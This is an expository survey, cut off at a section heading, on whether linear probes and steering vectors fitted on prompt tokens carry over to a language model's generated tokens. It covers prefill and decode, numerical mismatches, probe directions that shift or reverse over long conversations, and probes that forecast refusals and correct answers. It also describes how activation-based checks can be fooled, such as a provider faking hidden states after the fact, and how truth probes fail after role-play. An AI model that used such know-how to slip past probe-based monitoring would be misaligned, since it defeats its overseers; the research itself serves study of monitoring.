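# Do probes and steering vectors found on prompt tokens transfer to generated tokens?

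## Hidden states, probes, steering vectors and the two kinds of position

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal numbers at one word and returns a score for some property, such as whether the model will refuse a request. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to those internal numbers to change what the model writes. Researchers often find both on a prompt, because its text is fixed and the model needs to run over it only once, and then use them on the reply while the model writes it. Published results on whether they work on the reply are mixed, and understanding those results requires knowing what a model computes at a word of the prompt and at a word of its reply.

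### Tokens, layers and the chat template

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Suppose a user types "How do I pick a lock?" and the model replies "Start with a tension wrench." If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the question has seven tokens and the reply has six. Before a chat model receives the question, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of fixed tokens that mark where the user's and the assistant's turns begin and end. If the template puts three tokens before the question and three after it, the prompt fills positions 1 to 13, with the question at positions 4 to 10, and the reply fills positions 14 to 19.

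Many studies take their measurements at position 13, the last prompt token. A large part of the appeal is that every prompt ends with the same token, so two hidden states taken there can differ only because of the text before them. The model also produces the first word of its reply from this position. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which concerns models that write by filling in masked tokens, numbers the closing template tokens backward from the end of the prompt, so a given number refers to the same structural token however long the user's message is.

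Most current chat models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. The model first turns each token into a vector of a few thousand numbers, called its hidden state or activation. *LLM-42* (2026), a paper on software for running such models, describes how every token's state passes through the layers in sequence. In each layer, self-attention brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the state at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the state into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and samples the next token from them.

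Attention in these models is causal, meaning that each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The example contains the word "a" twice, at positions 8 and 16. Both copies enter the first layer as the same vector but leave the last layer with different hidden states, because position 16 also receives information from the rest of the question, the template and the words "Start with".

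### Prefill and decode

The model handles the prompt and the reply in two phases. In the first, prefill, it processes positions 1 to 13 in parallel. Each layer also computes a key vector and a value vector from the state at each position, which later positions use to retrieve information from it. The software stores these vectors in the key-value cache so that the model does not have to process the prompt again. The state at position 13 produces the first logits, from which the sampler picks "Start".

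The model then begins decode. It takes "Start" as input at position 14, computes that single position using the cache, adds one key and value per layer, and produces the logits that lead to "with". It repeats this step for every further token. No hidden state for "Start" exists until the sampler chooses it, so a probe at position 13 can only predict the reply.

One might expect two phases to give two kinds of hidden state. In a standard causal transformer they do not. Write x₁, …, xₜ for the tokens up to position t. With the weights fixed, the hidden state at position t and layer ℓ depends on these tokens and on nothing else:

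hₜ(ℓ) = F_ℓ(x₁, …, xₜ)

The input to the first layer depends only on the tokens and their positions in the sequence. If the states entering a layer are the same in both phases, then its keys and values are also the same, whether the model computes them or reads them from the cache, and so are the states leaving the layer. By induction, the states are the same at every layer. The function F does not depend on whether a user typed a token or the sampler picked it.

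*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) makes practical use of this. Prefill and decode perform the same mathematical operations, so anyone who has a finished reply can run the prompt and reply through the model as one sequence and get the activations at every position at once. Running a model over a fixed text is called teacher forcing, and it works equally well on a reply that a person or another model wrote. Text that the studied model wrote itself is called on-policy text. *DiFR* also describes a problem for customers who want to check hidden states to verify that a provider ran the right model. A dishonest provider could make up any text, compute the states for it afterwards, and pass the check, even though the model never sampled the text.

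The equality holds when nobody alters the model's hidden states. If researchers add a vector to them during decode, the altered keys and values stay in the cache, and a later run over the same text without the vector gives different states.

### Rounding, and one real exception

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the sum of a long list depends slightly on the order of addition, and the software may choose a different order for a long prefill than for a one-token decode step. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this changes the logits. After a model generated a reply, they prefilled the prompt with longer and longer stretches of that reply and compared the logits from generation and prefill bit for bit. For Llama 3.1 8B in the default mode of vLLM, a widely used serving program, 53 of 384 pairs matched exactly. In a mode that fixes the order of operations,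 all 384 matched. That mode did not eliminate the mismatches for Gemma 3 4B, but the paper's own engine matched every pair on both models. The mismatches therefore come from the software's arithmetic, not the architecture.

A count of exact matches doesn't show how large the errors are. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) gives a rough estimate from a related comparison, in which the same small model was run in two 16-bit number formats. Averaged over 50 prompts, the hidden states at the first generated token differed by less than 1.3% in relative size at every layer, and the angle between them stayed below one degree. Errors of this size are unlikely to matter for a probe.

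When two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny numerical error can decide which one the model picks, and from then on the replies differ in both text and hidden states. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing only the hardware or batch size could alter the length of a response by up to 9,000 tokens, even when the model always took the top-scoring token. The variation nearly vanished in 32-bit precision. A researcher who wants the states behind a reply should therefore store its tokens and run the model over exactly those, since generating again may produce a different reply.

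Some newer architectures compute different things in prefill and decode. *ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) describes one that replaces attention with a small network whose weights change with every token. Decode applies each change exactly, while prefill approximates the series of changes in parallel. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the two computations agreed on the most likely next token 89.5% of the time on documents of about 4,000 tokens. The agreement was 99.0 to 99.3% for Gated DeltaNet, an older design in which both phases compute the same function. A probe fitted in prefill could therefore give wrong results during decode in ParaTTT, even on identical text.

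In an ordinary transformer, the same token sequence produces the same hidden states, apart from rounding, whether the model reads it or generates it. Prompt and generated positions differ in the text at the position and the text before it. Prompt positions contain the user's words and template tokens, while generated positions contain tokens the model chose, in the assistant's turn and later in the sequence. The transfer problem is therefore a familiar one in statistics, where a tool fitted on one population is applied to another.

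### Reading a direction

A linear probe gives a hidden state h the score

score = w·h + b

Here w is a vector of weights with as many entries as h, w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and b is a constant. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples, such as the states at the last prompt token for requests that a model refused and requests that it answered. A simpler choice of w, which needs no fitting, is the difference of means, or the average state on the positive examples minus the average on the negative ones.

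The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe for refusal gives three refused requests scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.4, and two answered requests scores of 0.5 and −1.0. The refused request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

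AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it does not reflect a uniform shift in scores when a probe is applied to new positions. If every state at generated positions differs from its counterpart at prompt positions by the same vector c, all scores shift by w·c. The ranking and AUROC stay the same, but a threshold chosen on prompts may now flag everything or nothing. If the property lies along a different direction at the new positions, the ranking also gets worse.

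Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite ways. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common size for hidden states, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. A value of 0.3 is therefore much larger than chance would typically produce, although the two vectors still point in very different directions.

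### Changing a state along a direction

Steering replaces a hidden state h with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. The step assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that the directions of different concepts unavoidably overlap, which would explain why one vector works on some inputs and fails on others. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) names another weakness: the formula adds the same amount however much of the behaviour is already present.

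Removal works differently. Researchers collect one or more directions as the columns of a matrix Q, make them perpendicular to each other and of length one, and replace h with

h − QQᵀh

The term QQᵀh is the part of h that lies in the space spanned by those directions. Removing it leaves h with no component in that space, so a probe whose w lies in the space returns b for every input. Removal hardly changes states that already have almost no component there, which is one reason directions found at one position can have little effect at another.

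*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for using the difference of means as a steering vector. For pairs of states h₊ and h₋ from examples with and without the target behaviour, the fixed vector v that brings h₋ + v closest to h₊ in average squared distance is the mean of h₊ − h₋, since the mean is always the constant with the smallest average squared error. This average is over the states used to compute the vector. The theorem assumes no link between those states and the ones to which researchers later add v, and Im and Li leave open how steering carries over to new distributions.

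### Where common recipes extract and apply a direction

Every recipe thus has two positions, one for extraction and one for application. Two methods from 2023 set the pattern that later work varies.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, wrote pairs of multiple-choice questions ending in different answer letters, one for the target behaviour and one for its opposite. They took the difference between the states at the letter, averaged it over all pairs, and added the result at every position after the user's prompt. With Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (a willingness to accept changes by its developers) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The letter is in the position of the model's reply, but the researchers wrote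 it, so the extraction is a case of teacher forcing. The states at the letter always separated by whether it was A or B, but they separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way up the layers.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used two extraction positions. For concepts such as truthfulness or happiness, they put a scenario into a template that ends just before the model would rate the scenario, and read the last token. For what they call functions, such as lying, they read every token of a response, reasoning that the model must carry out the function anew for each token. Their results also differed between tokens only a few positions apart in the same template. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, a hint at a random answer lowered the accuracy of the happiness reading from 79.2% to 67.8% at the last token, but only from 76.5% to 74.6%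 at the word "happiness".

| Recipe | Extraction position | Application position |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition, Panickssery and colleagues | Answer letter supplied by the researchers | Every position after the user's prompt |
| Representation engineering for functions, Zou and colleagues | Every token of a supplied response | Every token of the model's output |
| Probe at the last prompt token, as in the concept readings of Zou and colleagues | Last token of the template | The same token in new prompts |
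| Steering with a concept direction, Zou and colleagues | Last token of the template | While the model continues a text |
| Steering of open-ended answers, Im and Li | End of a supplied response | Generated tokens |

Steering methods that share a name can still differ. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) follows contrastive activation addition but adds the vector at every position, including those in the prompt. Researchers have only recently begun to study extraction as a separate choice. For example, *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) examines both the source text and the position from which vectors are extracted.

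### Three questions about transfer

"Does it transfer?" can mean three things, each with its own test.

To test whether a prompt state predicts the output, researchers train a probe at position 13 on some prompts, using labels from the replies that followed, and test it at position 13 on others. Because the probe stays at the same position, this doesn't test transfer to generated tokens. The probe's accuracy is limited because the same prompt always gives the same state, while sampling may produce a refusal on one draw and an answer on the next. The probe may also predict well just by detecting the topic, if the model tends to refuse questions about locks.

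**Does the same probe work on generated tokens?** The probe now scores positions 14 to 19, with w and b unchanged. All its training examples came from a single template token, but these positions hold generated tokens such as "Start" and "with". A good forecast at position 13 is no evidence that the probe's scores at these positions are meaningful.

**Does a direction from the prompt change generation as intended?** To test this, researchers add or remove the direction during decoding and judge the resulting text. A direction that classifies accurately may still fail to steer generation. Zou and colleagues used several methods to extract directions for how pleasant a situation is, then added them while a Llama 2 chat model wrote 40-token continuations of unfinished scenarios. The direction from logistic regression, a standard way to fit a probe, classified scenarios most accurately but changed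 the model's writing little or not at all. The difference of means did well at both classification and steering. Removal can also fail across positions. In *DecodeShare* (2026), removing a subspace estimated during prefill affected decoding about as much as removing a random one.

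## How hidden states change as a text goes on

Since prefill and decode give the same states for the same tokens, a direction that works on a prompt but not on a reply must fail because the text is different. The states can change with the token, the speaker, the amount of preceding text and the distance from the prompt. How much these changes harm a probe depends on how the states move relative to the probe's direction.

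### Offset, rotation and reversal

Suppose a probe for refusal gives normally distributed scores at the last prompt token. Requests that the model answers have a mean score of −1, requests that it refuses have a mean of +1, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The gap between a random refused score and a random answered score then has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so

AUROC = Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92

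where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the probe flags every score above 0 and the groups are equally large, its accuracy is Φ(1), or 84%. The table gives the results when the same probe moves to new positions and the states there have changed.

| Change at the new positions | Mean scores, answered and refused | AUROC | Accuracy at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
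| None | −1 and +1 | 0.92 | 84% |
| Common offset of +3 | +2 and +4 | 0.92 | 51% |
| Rotation by 60 degrees | −0.5 and +0.5 | 0.76 | 69% |
| Reversal | +1 and −1 | 0.08 | 16% |

After the offset, the probe flags almost everything, but moving the threshold to 3 brings the accuracy back to 84%. After the rotation, the line between the two group means is 60 degrees from the probe's direction. Since cos 60° = 0.5, only half the gap now lies along the probe, while the noise (assumed equal in all directions) is as large as before. Changing the threshold can't restore the lost separation, so the researcher has to fit a new direction. After a reversal, the probe separates the groups as well as before, but the researcher has to notice the reversal and change the probe's sign.

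Shifts and reversals are harder to spot when they affect only some examples. If half the examples shift by +3 and the rest don't, AUROC falls to 0.77. If one example in ten reverses, AUROC is still 0.84, so a probe that is systematically wrong about some subject can look only slightly worse overall.

Real probes show these changes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. Chat formatting shifted the absolute scores, so they reported differences between scores. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to show emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model misaligned more broadly. Truth probes fitted before and after this fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of about 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. That rotation came from a change in the weights, but a change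 in the text can have a larger effect, as the reversal in an unmodified model described later shows.

### New tokens and a longer context

Every token starts from its own vector, so states at different positions differ somewhat. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) describes FLAS, a learned steering method that computes a separate vector for each token instead of adding the same one to all of them. The vectors for different tokens had an average cosine similarity of only 0.294, and they were more similar within the prompt or within the generated text than between the two. FLAS therefore learned to steer prompt and generated tokens differently, but this doesn't prove that a single vector from the prompt would fail on the reply.

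Hidden states also depend on how much text precedes them. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran two pretrained models on ordinary text and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the states at each position, which is roughly the number of independent ways the states vary from one text to another. This dimension rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant in artificial data whose statistics did not change over time. Recent context also accounted for much of the variance in the states, with up to 80% of a state's variance lying in the space spanned by the states at the previous 500 tokens.

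States far into a reply therefore vary in ways that states near the start do not, and some of that variation may add noise along a probe's direction. If the noise in the toy example doubled and the group means stayed the same, AUROC would drop to 0.76, as it did after the rotation. Lubana and colleagues measured the states as a whole, so the size of this effect for any particular probe is unknown.

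### A different speaker

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, isolated the effect of the speaker by placing the same message in an assistant, user or system turn of each model's own chat template. They write the state at a token of the message as approximately

h ≈ c + u + ε

where c represents the content, u is an extra vector that appears only in the assistant's turn, and ε is everything else. Ignoring ε, moving the message from the user to the assistant changes a probe's score by w·u. A probe at right angles to u gives both speakers the same score, while one that points partly along u has an offset like the one in the toy example.

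In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the assistant's version was distinct in this way. In Qwen3.8-27B, it was separate from the other two versions at all 64 layers for all 75 held-out messages. The difference is concentrated in a few directions. In the models where Li and colleagues tested this, replacing a state's values along eight directions per layer with those from the user's version removed 74 to 94% of the difference in next-token predictions, while using eight random directions removed 3 to 8%. A probe may therefore miss the offset entirely or pick up a large part of it, and the issue may hardly arise in the 12 models without a distinct assistant version. The texts were identical and the model need not have written any of them, so only the turn assigned by the template mattered here.

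### A factuality direction that reverses

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, held the token and the speaker fixed and changed only the context. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google, and with yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" The model processed each question twice, once with the assistant answering "Yes" and once with it answering "No". The factual answer was "Yes" for half the questions. The researchers fitted a logistic regression on the hidden state at the answer token to predict whether the answer was factual, training on 90% of a set of generic questions and testing on the other 10%.

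They then put a conversation before the questions and measured how well the same direction still separated the answers. Their margin score is

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, a⁻ is the other answer, and the sum runs over all questions. The margin is positive if factual answers score higher and negative if they score lower. Any offset that the two answers to a question share cancels in the subtraction, so a shift of the whole conversation's scores cannot by itself make the margin negative.

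They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with false answers. The direction reversed on held-out science questions, and so did a direction for ethical answers fitted in the same way. An obvious explanation is that the regression had found a direction for the answer the model is supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. To rule this out, the researchers added opposite-day versions of the training questions, still labelled by the facts, and refitted the direction so that it had to work whether or not the model was supposed to answer truthfully.

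The margin still reversed over two longer conversations. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same throughout on generic questions, but became negative on questions about the subject of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" At the start, a denial of conscious experience scored as more factual than a claim to have it, and by the end the claim scored higher. In the consciousness conversation, the scores for all the answers also shifted somewhat towards "non-factual", so there was an offset as well as a reversal.

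The model's own answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy on generic factual questions was 99% with no context and 95% after either conversation, but it fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on consciousness questions and from 77.8% to zero on chakra questions. A test on generic questions alone would have shown only a drop of four percentage points.

The researchers replayed existing scripts for both conversations, so Gemma had written neither. When they kept the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write the replies, the direction reversed in much the same way. The shift therefore does not require the model to have written the text. It can affect a probe on a long prompt as well as on a reply, and researchers can look for it by teacher forcing. This comparison rests on a single conversation, though, and the similarity is in the overall pattern.

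Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the states change with the role the model is playing. In a script where two language models argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Adding a single exchange in which the model criticises its earlier claims about chakras moved the margin much of the way back, though not above zero. Stories had far less effect. The states hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. They changed more after one about a conscious language model, but less than in the conversations.

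The effect first appeared about a third of the way up the layers, where factuality became readable, and persisted in later layers. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. In Qwen3 14B, the researchers could replicate only the opposite-day result, because that model answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation.

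They also tested steering with a different direction, taken from the token just before the answer, which predicted whether the answer would be "Yes" or "No". With no context, adding this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to everything. The effect was much the same after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakra conversation, adding the direction made the model more likely to answer "No". A steering vector that works as intended after one long conversation can therefore have the opposite effect after another. Because this direction came from a different position, the experiment does not establish that the factuality direction causes the answers.

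Some changes of role move a truth probe less than this. Sturgeon and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B to speak as Darwin and other historical figures. The model took on the identity in every test, but its truth scores changed little. There was some movement in the same direction, since false statements that the figure would have believed scored higher than comparable ones that the figure would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues applied the probe to the last token of a statement in the user's turn, whereas Lampinen and colleagues used the assistant's answer, but Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they scored the statements in the assistant's turn. The two studies also differ in the model, the questions and the length of the role-play, any of which could explain the disagreement.

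### How quickly the prompt's influence fades

In those conversations, the text that changed the hidden states was still accumulating. A prompt instead gets farther from the newest tokens as the reply grows. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) measured how much of the prompt remains in later hidden states. The title refers to a theorem in physics that a black hole keeps almost no trace of the matter that formed it.

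Xiang put two different prompts before the same continuation, a passage written by people, and subtracted the hidden states of one run from those of the other at each distance t from the prompt. The text after the prompt is identical in the two runs, so any remaining difference must come from the prompt. Had each prompt led to its own reply, the replies would have added differences of their own. The main measurements used 100 pairs of each of four kinds, from sentences with one word changed to completely unrelated sentences, with eight continuations per pair. Averaged over continuations, the difference shrank approximately as a power of the distance:

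difference ∝ t^(−α)

In the deeper layers of trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7. In untrained networks of the same design it was about 0.2 to 0.5, so training makes the prompt's effect fade faster. With α = 0.6, the difference at token 1,024 is about 8% of its size at token 16. Unrelated prompts start out further apart than prompts that differ in one word, but both differences faded at almost the same rate (α = 0.70 and 0.69 in layer 11 of Pythia-160m, a small research model).

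The variation between continuations stayed nearly constant in the trained models, so the prompt also became harder to detect. If the gap in the toy example shrank to 8% and the noise stayed the same, AUROC would be about 0.55. That figure applies to a property of the prompt that the later text doesn't repeat. A real reply usually stays on the subject, so a probe may pick up the property from the reply itself.

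Attention explains much of the fading. If a token spreads its attention evenly over P prompt tokens and i later ones, the prompt's share is P/(P + i), which falls roughly as 1/i for large i. Later tokens also take in information from the prompt and pass it on, which slows the loss. When Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt tokens to offset their shrinking share, α in layer 11 of Pythia-160m fell from 0.65 to 0.25.

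The theorem puts an upper limit on the difference in the final layer of a model with L layers:

difference ≤ C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

The theorem holds for transformers with softmax attention that normalise the input to each block, provided the attention scores are bounded and the states never come too close to zero before normalisation. It does not cover sliding-window attention, in which a token can attend to only a fixed number of earlier ones. The constant C is very large in trained networks. Even going by the early layers of Pythia-160m, the limit would be informative only after hundreds of millions of tokens. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor contradicts the measured values of α.

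Those measurements come from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and no chat training, and instructions may continue to influence a model trained on dialogue for longer. In the Qwen2.5 models, the fading slowed in most layers between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. Some of the prompt's influence also persists through the generated text itself. When small models wrote freely from prompts in different languages, a classifier given only the text around token 512 could still identify the prompt's language with 81 to 84% accuracy, although it could no longer detect changes in detail, phrasing or genre. The prompt had set the language of the first words, and the models continued in the language of the preceding text.

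The speaker's effect on hidden states can fade much less over a message than the effect of ordinary wording. Li and colleagues compared the first third of a message with the last third. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the assistant's and user's versions kept 99% of its size, the difference between the user's and system's versions kept 50%, and the difference made by changing one word in an earlier sentence kept 39%. A direction that depends on whose turn it is could therefore stay useful, or stay shifted, throughout a reply, even when the effect of a detail in the question has mostly faded.

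### What generated states contain that prompt states lack

A reply can also make the content of the prompt easier to recover. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions, without the images, and asked it to imagine each scene. They collected the final-layer states at the prompt tokens and at 128 generated tokens. They used these states to measure the similarity between each pair of captions, and used DINOv2, a vision model, to measure the similarity between the matching pair of images. They then scored how well the two sets of similarities agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and unrelated sets score about 0.

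The average state over all generated tokens scored 0.410, while the best single generated token scored 0.291. The average over prompt tokens scored only 0.184, no better than single tokens near the end of the prompt. This may be because causal attention prevents early prompt tokens from receiving information from the rest of the caption, so including them dilutes the average. Generated tokens all come after the full caption, and different parts of the reply seem to add different information about the scene. Shuffling the images among the captions eliminated the benefit of averaging, so the benefit does not come from smoothing alone.

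The choice of layer may exaggerate the gap between prompt and generated states. The main comparison used the final layer, but prompt states matched the images best in the middle layers and generated states in late ones. Part of the generated states' advantage may also come from facts the model recalls as it writes. Given a caption about the Poolbeg power station, Qwen3-14B wrote that it was in Dublin, which the caption did not mention. Agreement with images also measures general content, so a direction for something narrower, such as deception, may not benefit from averaging in the same way.

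Agreement rose and fell in a regular pattern as the reply moved from a generic opening, to repeating the prompt and recalling facts, to describing the scene. In one test, the researchers turned off the model's thinking mode and began its reply with "Let me recall what I know". Agreement jumped at this phrase, although it describes no scene. Hidden states only a few tokens apart can therefore differ sharply in how much of the prompt's content they make available.

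Wang and colleagues then generated replies with Qwen3-14B and the weaker OLMo3-7B-Think and ran both models over both sets. The regular pattern disappeared whenever a model processed text it had not written. Qwen's average over its own replies improved with every added stretch of text, but its average over OLMo's replies improved at first and then got worse. They suspect that errors in OLMo's text, such as placing the Poolbeg station in Ontario, caused the decline. OLMo's hidden states matched the images better on Qwen's text than on its own.

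Wang and colleagues take the missing pattern as a sign that these changes depend on how a model processes its own output. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that replayed conversations affected Gemma in much the same way as the one it helped write, because the two experiments measured different things. Lampinen and colleagues kept the replayed and generated conversations on the same subject and looked for a reversal along one direction, while Wang and colleagues tracked the overall arrangement of the states through replies that differed in wording and accuracy. Who wrote a text can affect the hidden states only through the text itself, but different models write different text. A probe fitted on one model's replies may therefore need a separate test on another model's own replies, even when both models answer the same prompts.

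## What the last prompt token predicts about the text to come

Probes at the last prompt token can often predict whether a reply will be correct and whether it will be a refusal, sometimes very accurately. It is less clear how much they add to what can be predicted from the wording of the question alone, and whether the model uses the information the probes detect.

### Whether an answer will be correct

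Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on open-ended questions. The models always took the top-scoring token, so each question had one answer and one label. The researchers recorded the state at the question's last token and took as w the difference of means between questions the model went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong. The score of a new question is

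score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two means. They computed w on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and used it unchanged on other datasets.

The main baseline was a classifier that had no access to the model's states and used only an embedding of the question, a vector that a separate OpenAI model computes from the text. On TriviaQA itself, this classifier beat the direction for five of the six models. On new datasets, the direction usually did better. For questions such as "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?", the direction reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.88 and the classifier 0.66 to 0.71. The classifier had probably learned which trivia topics are hard, which helps little with questions about cities. The models' stated confidence was mostly a worse predictor than the direction, although on simple sums the stated confidence of Llama 3.3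 70B (0.91) beat the direction (0.84).

The direction failed on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60. Adding more trivia questions did not help. Directions computed on GSM8K itself did reasonably well on held-out GSM8K problems, so the states contain some information about success there, but along a different direction. Directions from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another. The direction for "will answer correctly" therefore depends on the subject, even when the token position stays the same.

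The trivia direction may measure something closer to confidence. Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions despite instructions to answer, and those questions scored lower than the ones they answered wrongly. Of the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein were among the highest-scoring.

Probes fitted directly on maths problems work better. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained logistic regressions on maths and programming problems, using validation data to choose the layer and one of the last few template tokens. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe predicted whether the model would solve a problem with an AUROC of 0.84, averaged over three maths datasets, compared with 0.64 for a classifier using the words of the prompt and 0.61 for one using only its length. For the general-purpose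 Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, the probe scored 0.68, lower than the 0.73 for length alone.

On programming problems, a classifier using the prompt's words was a stronger baseline, scoring 0.86 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B against the probe's 0.91. Prompt length scored only 0.64, so the choice of baseline matters a lot. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports 0.88 for a probe at the last prompt token on 444 programming tasks, against 0.66 for prompt length, but a classifier using the prompt's words might have come considerably closer to the probe.

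A forecast that beats such baselines may still depend more on the question than on the model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) predicted a model's success using probes on its own states and probes on other models' states. On full test sets, the two kinds of probe did about equally well in maths, and also on factual questions for two of three models. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict their own and each other's success from the question alone, and found little advantage for a model predicting itself. On problems built from logical premises, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that four simple features, including the number of premises and the prompt's length, beat every hidden-state probe that had to transfer.

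Lugoloobi and colleagues did find some information specific to the model. On competition maths, their probes predicted the failures of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, better than difficulty ratings based on students' results did. But the states encoded human difficulty more clearly. Across models, the probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the student-based ratings, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate.

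### Refusals and other behaviour

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested how early one can predict whether a reasoning model, which writes a long thinking passage before it answers, will refuse. They gave four models 2,500 harmful prompts and 6,750 harmless ones, many of which only look harmful. A reply counted as a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers classified the final answer as one. A probe on the final-layer state at the first thinking token, which is already part of the generated text, predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95.

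As a control, they fitted a classifier to the first generated word alone. With harmful and harmless prompts pooled, it scored 0.50 to 0.60, compared with 0.90 to 0.97 for the probe. The first word is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome. But the classifier was not given the prompt, so the control does not test how well the prompt's wording predicts the outcome.

They also fitted separate probes at 20 points in the prompt. These did poorly over most of the user's message and much better near its end. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, found a similar jump at the final tokens of a reading-comprehension question, while probes in its first quarter performed close to chance. This is to be expected, because causal attention lets each token use information only from itself and the tokens before it.

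The accuracy at the first thinking token makes sense if thinking rarely changes the outcome. To check this, Ri and colleagues cut thinking passages short and sampled eight final answers from each cut. They measured disagreement among the answers as 4q(1 − q), where q is the fraction that are refusals. This is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Average disagreement was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the thinking. When they turned thinking off, 70 to 97% of prompts kept the same majority outcome.

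Ashok and May forecast a wider range of behaviour. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B to explain its reasoning before choosing an answer, and trained linear probes on the state in layer 18 of 32 at the final input token, the colon after "Explanation". On ARC, a dataset of school science questions, the probe predicted the eventual choice 88% of the time. Accuracy was lower on several other datasets, so they used the probe's prediction only when its confidence reached a threshold set on validation data, and otherwise let the model write its explanation. Across 27 datasets, this reduced the computation needed to run the model by an average of 65%, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points.

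Ashok and May used the same approach to predict whether the model would refuse a request. On a jailbreak dataset, the probe was confident on 83% of the prompts, and more than 90% of those predictions were correct. On one set of answerable and unanswerable questions, it was confident on only about 15%. When the task was to predict whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong, accuracy was near chance. Ashok and May suggest that a probe can't detect errors that the model itself can't recognise. The multiple-choice format may also contribute, because lucky guesses count as correct. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided the format for that reason.

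| Study | Model | What the probe predicts | Position | Probe | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Six models, 7 to 70 billion parameters | Correct country for a city, after fitting on trivia | Last token of the question | 0.73–0.88 | Question embedding, 0.66–0.71 |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Correct maths solution | One of the last template tokens | 0.84 | Words of the prompt, 0.64 |
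| Lugoloobi and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B at low and high reasoning effort | Correct majority answer from five samples | One of the last template tokens | 0.78 and 0.64 | Words of the prompt, 0.68 and 0.58 |
| Ri and colleagues | Four reasoning models | Refusal in the final answer, all prompts pooled | First thinking token | 0.90–0.97 | First generated word, 0.50–0.60 |
| Ashok and May | Llama 3.1 8B | Choice on ARC after an explanation | Final input token | 88% accuracy | Chance |

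Scores are AUROCs except in the last row.

### Longer outputs and what happens along the way

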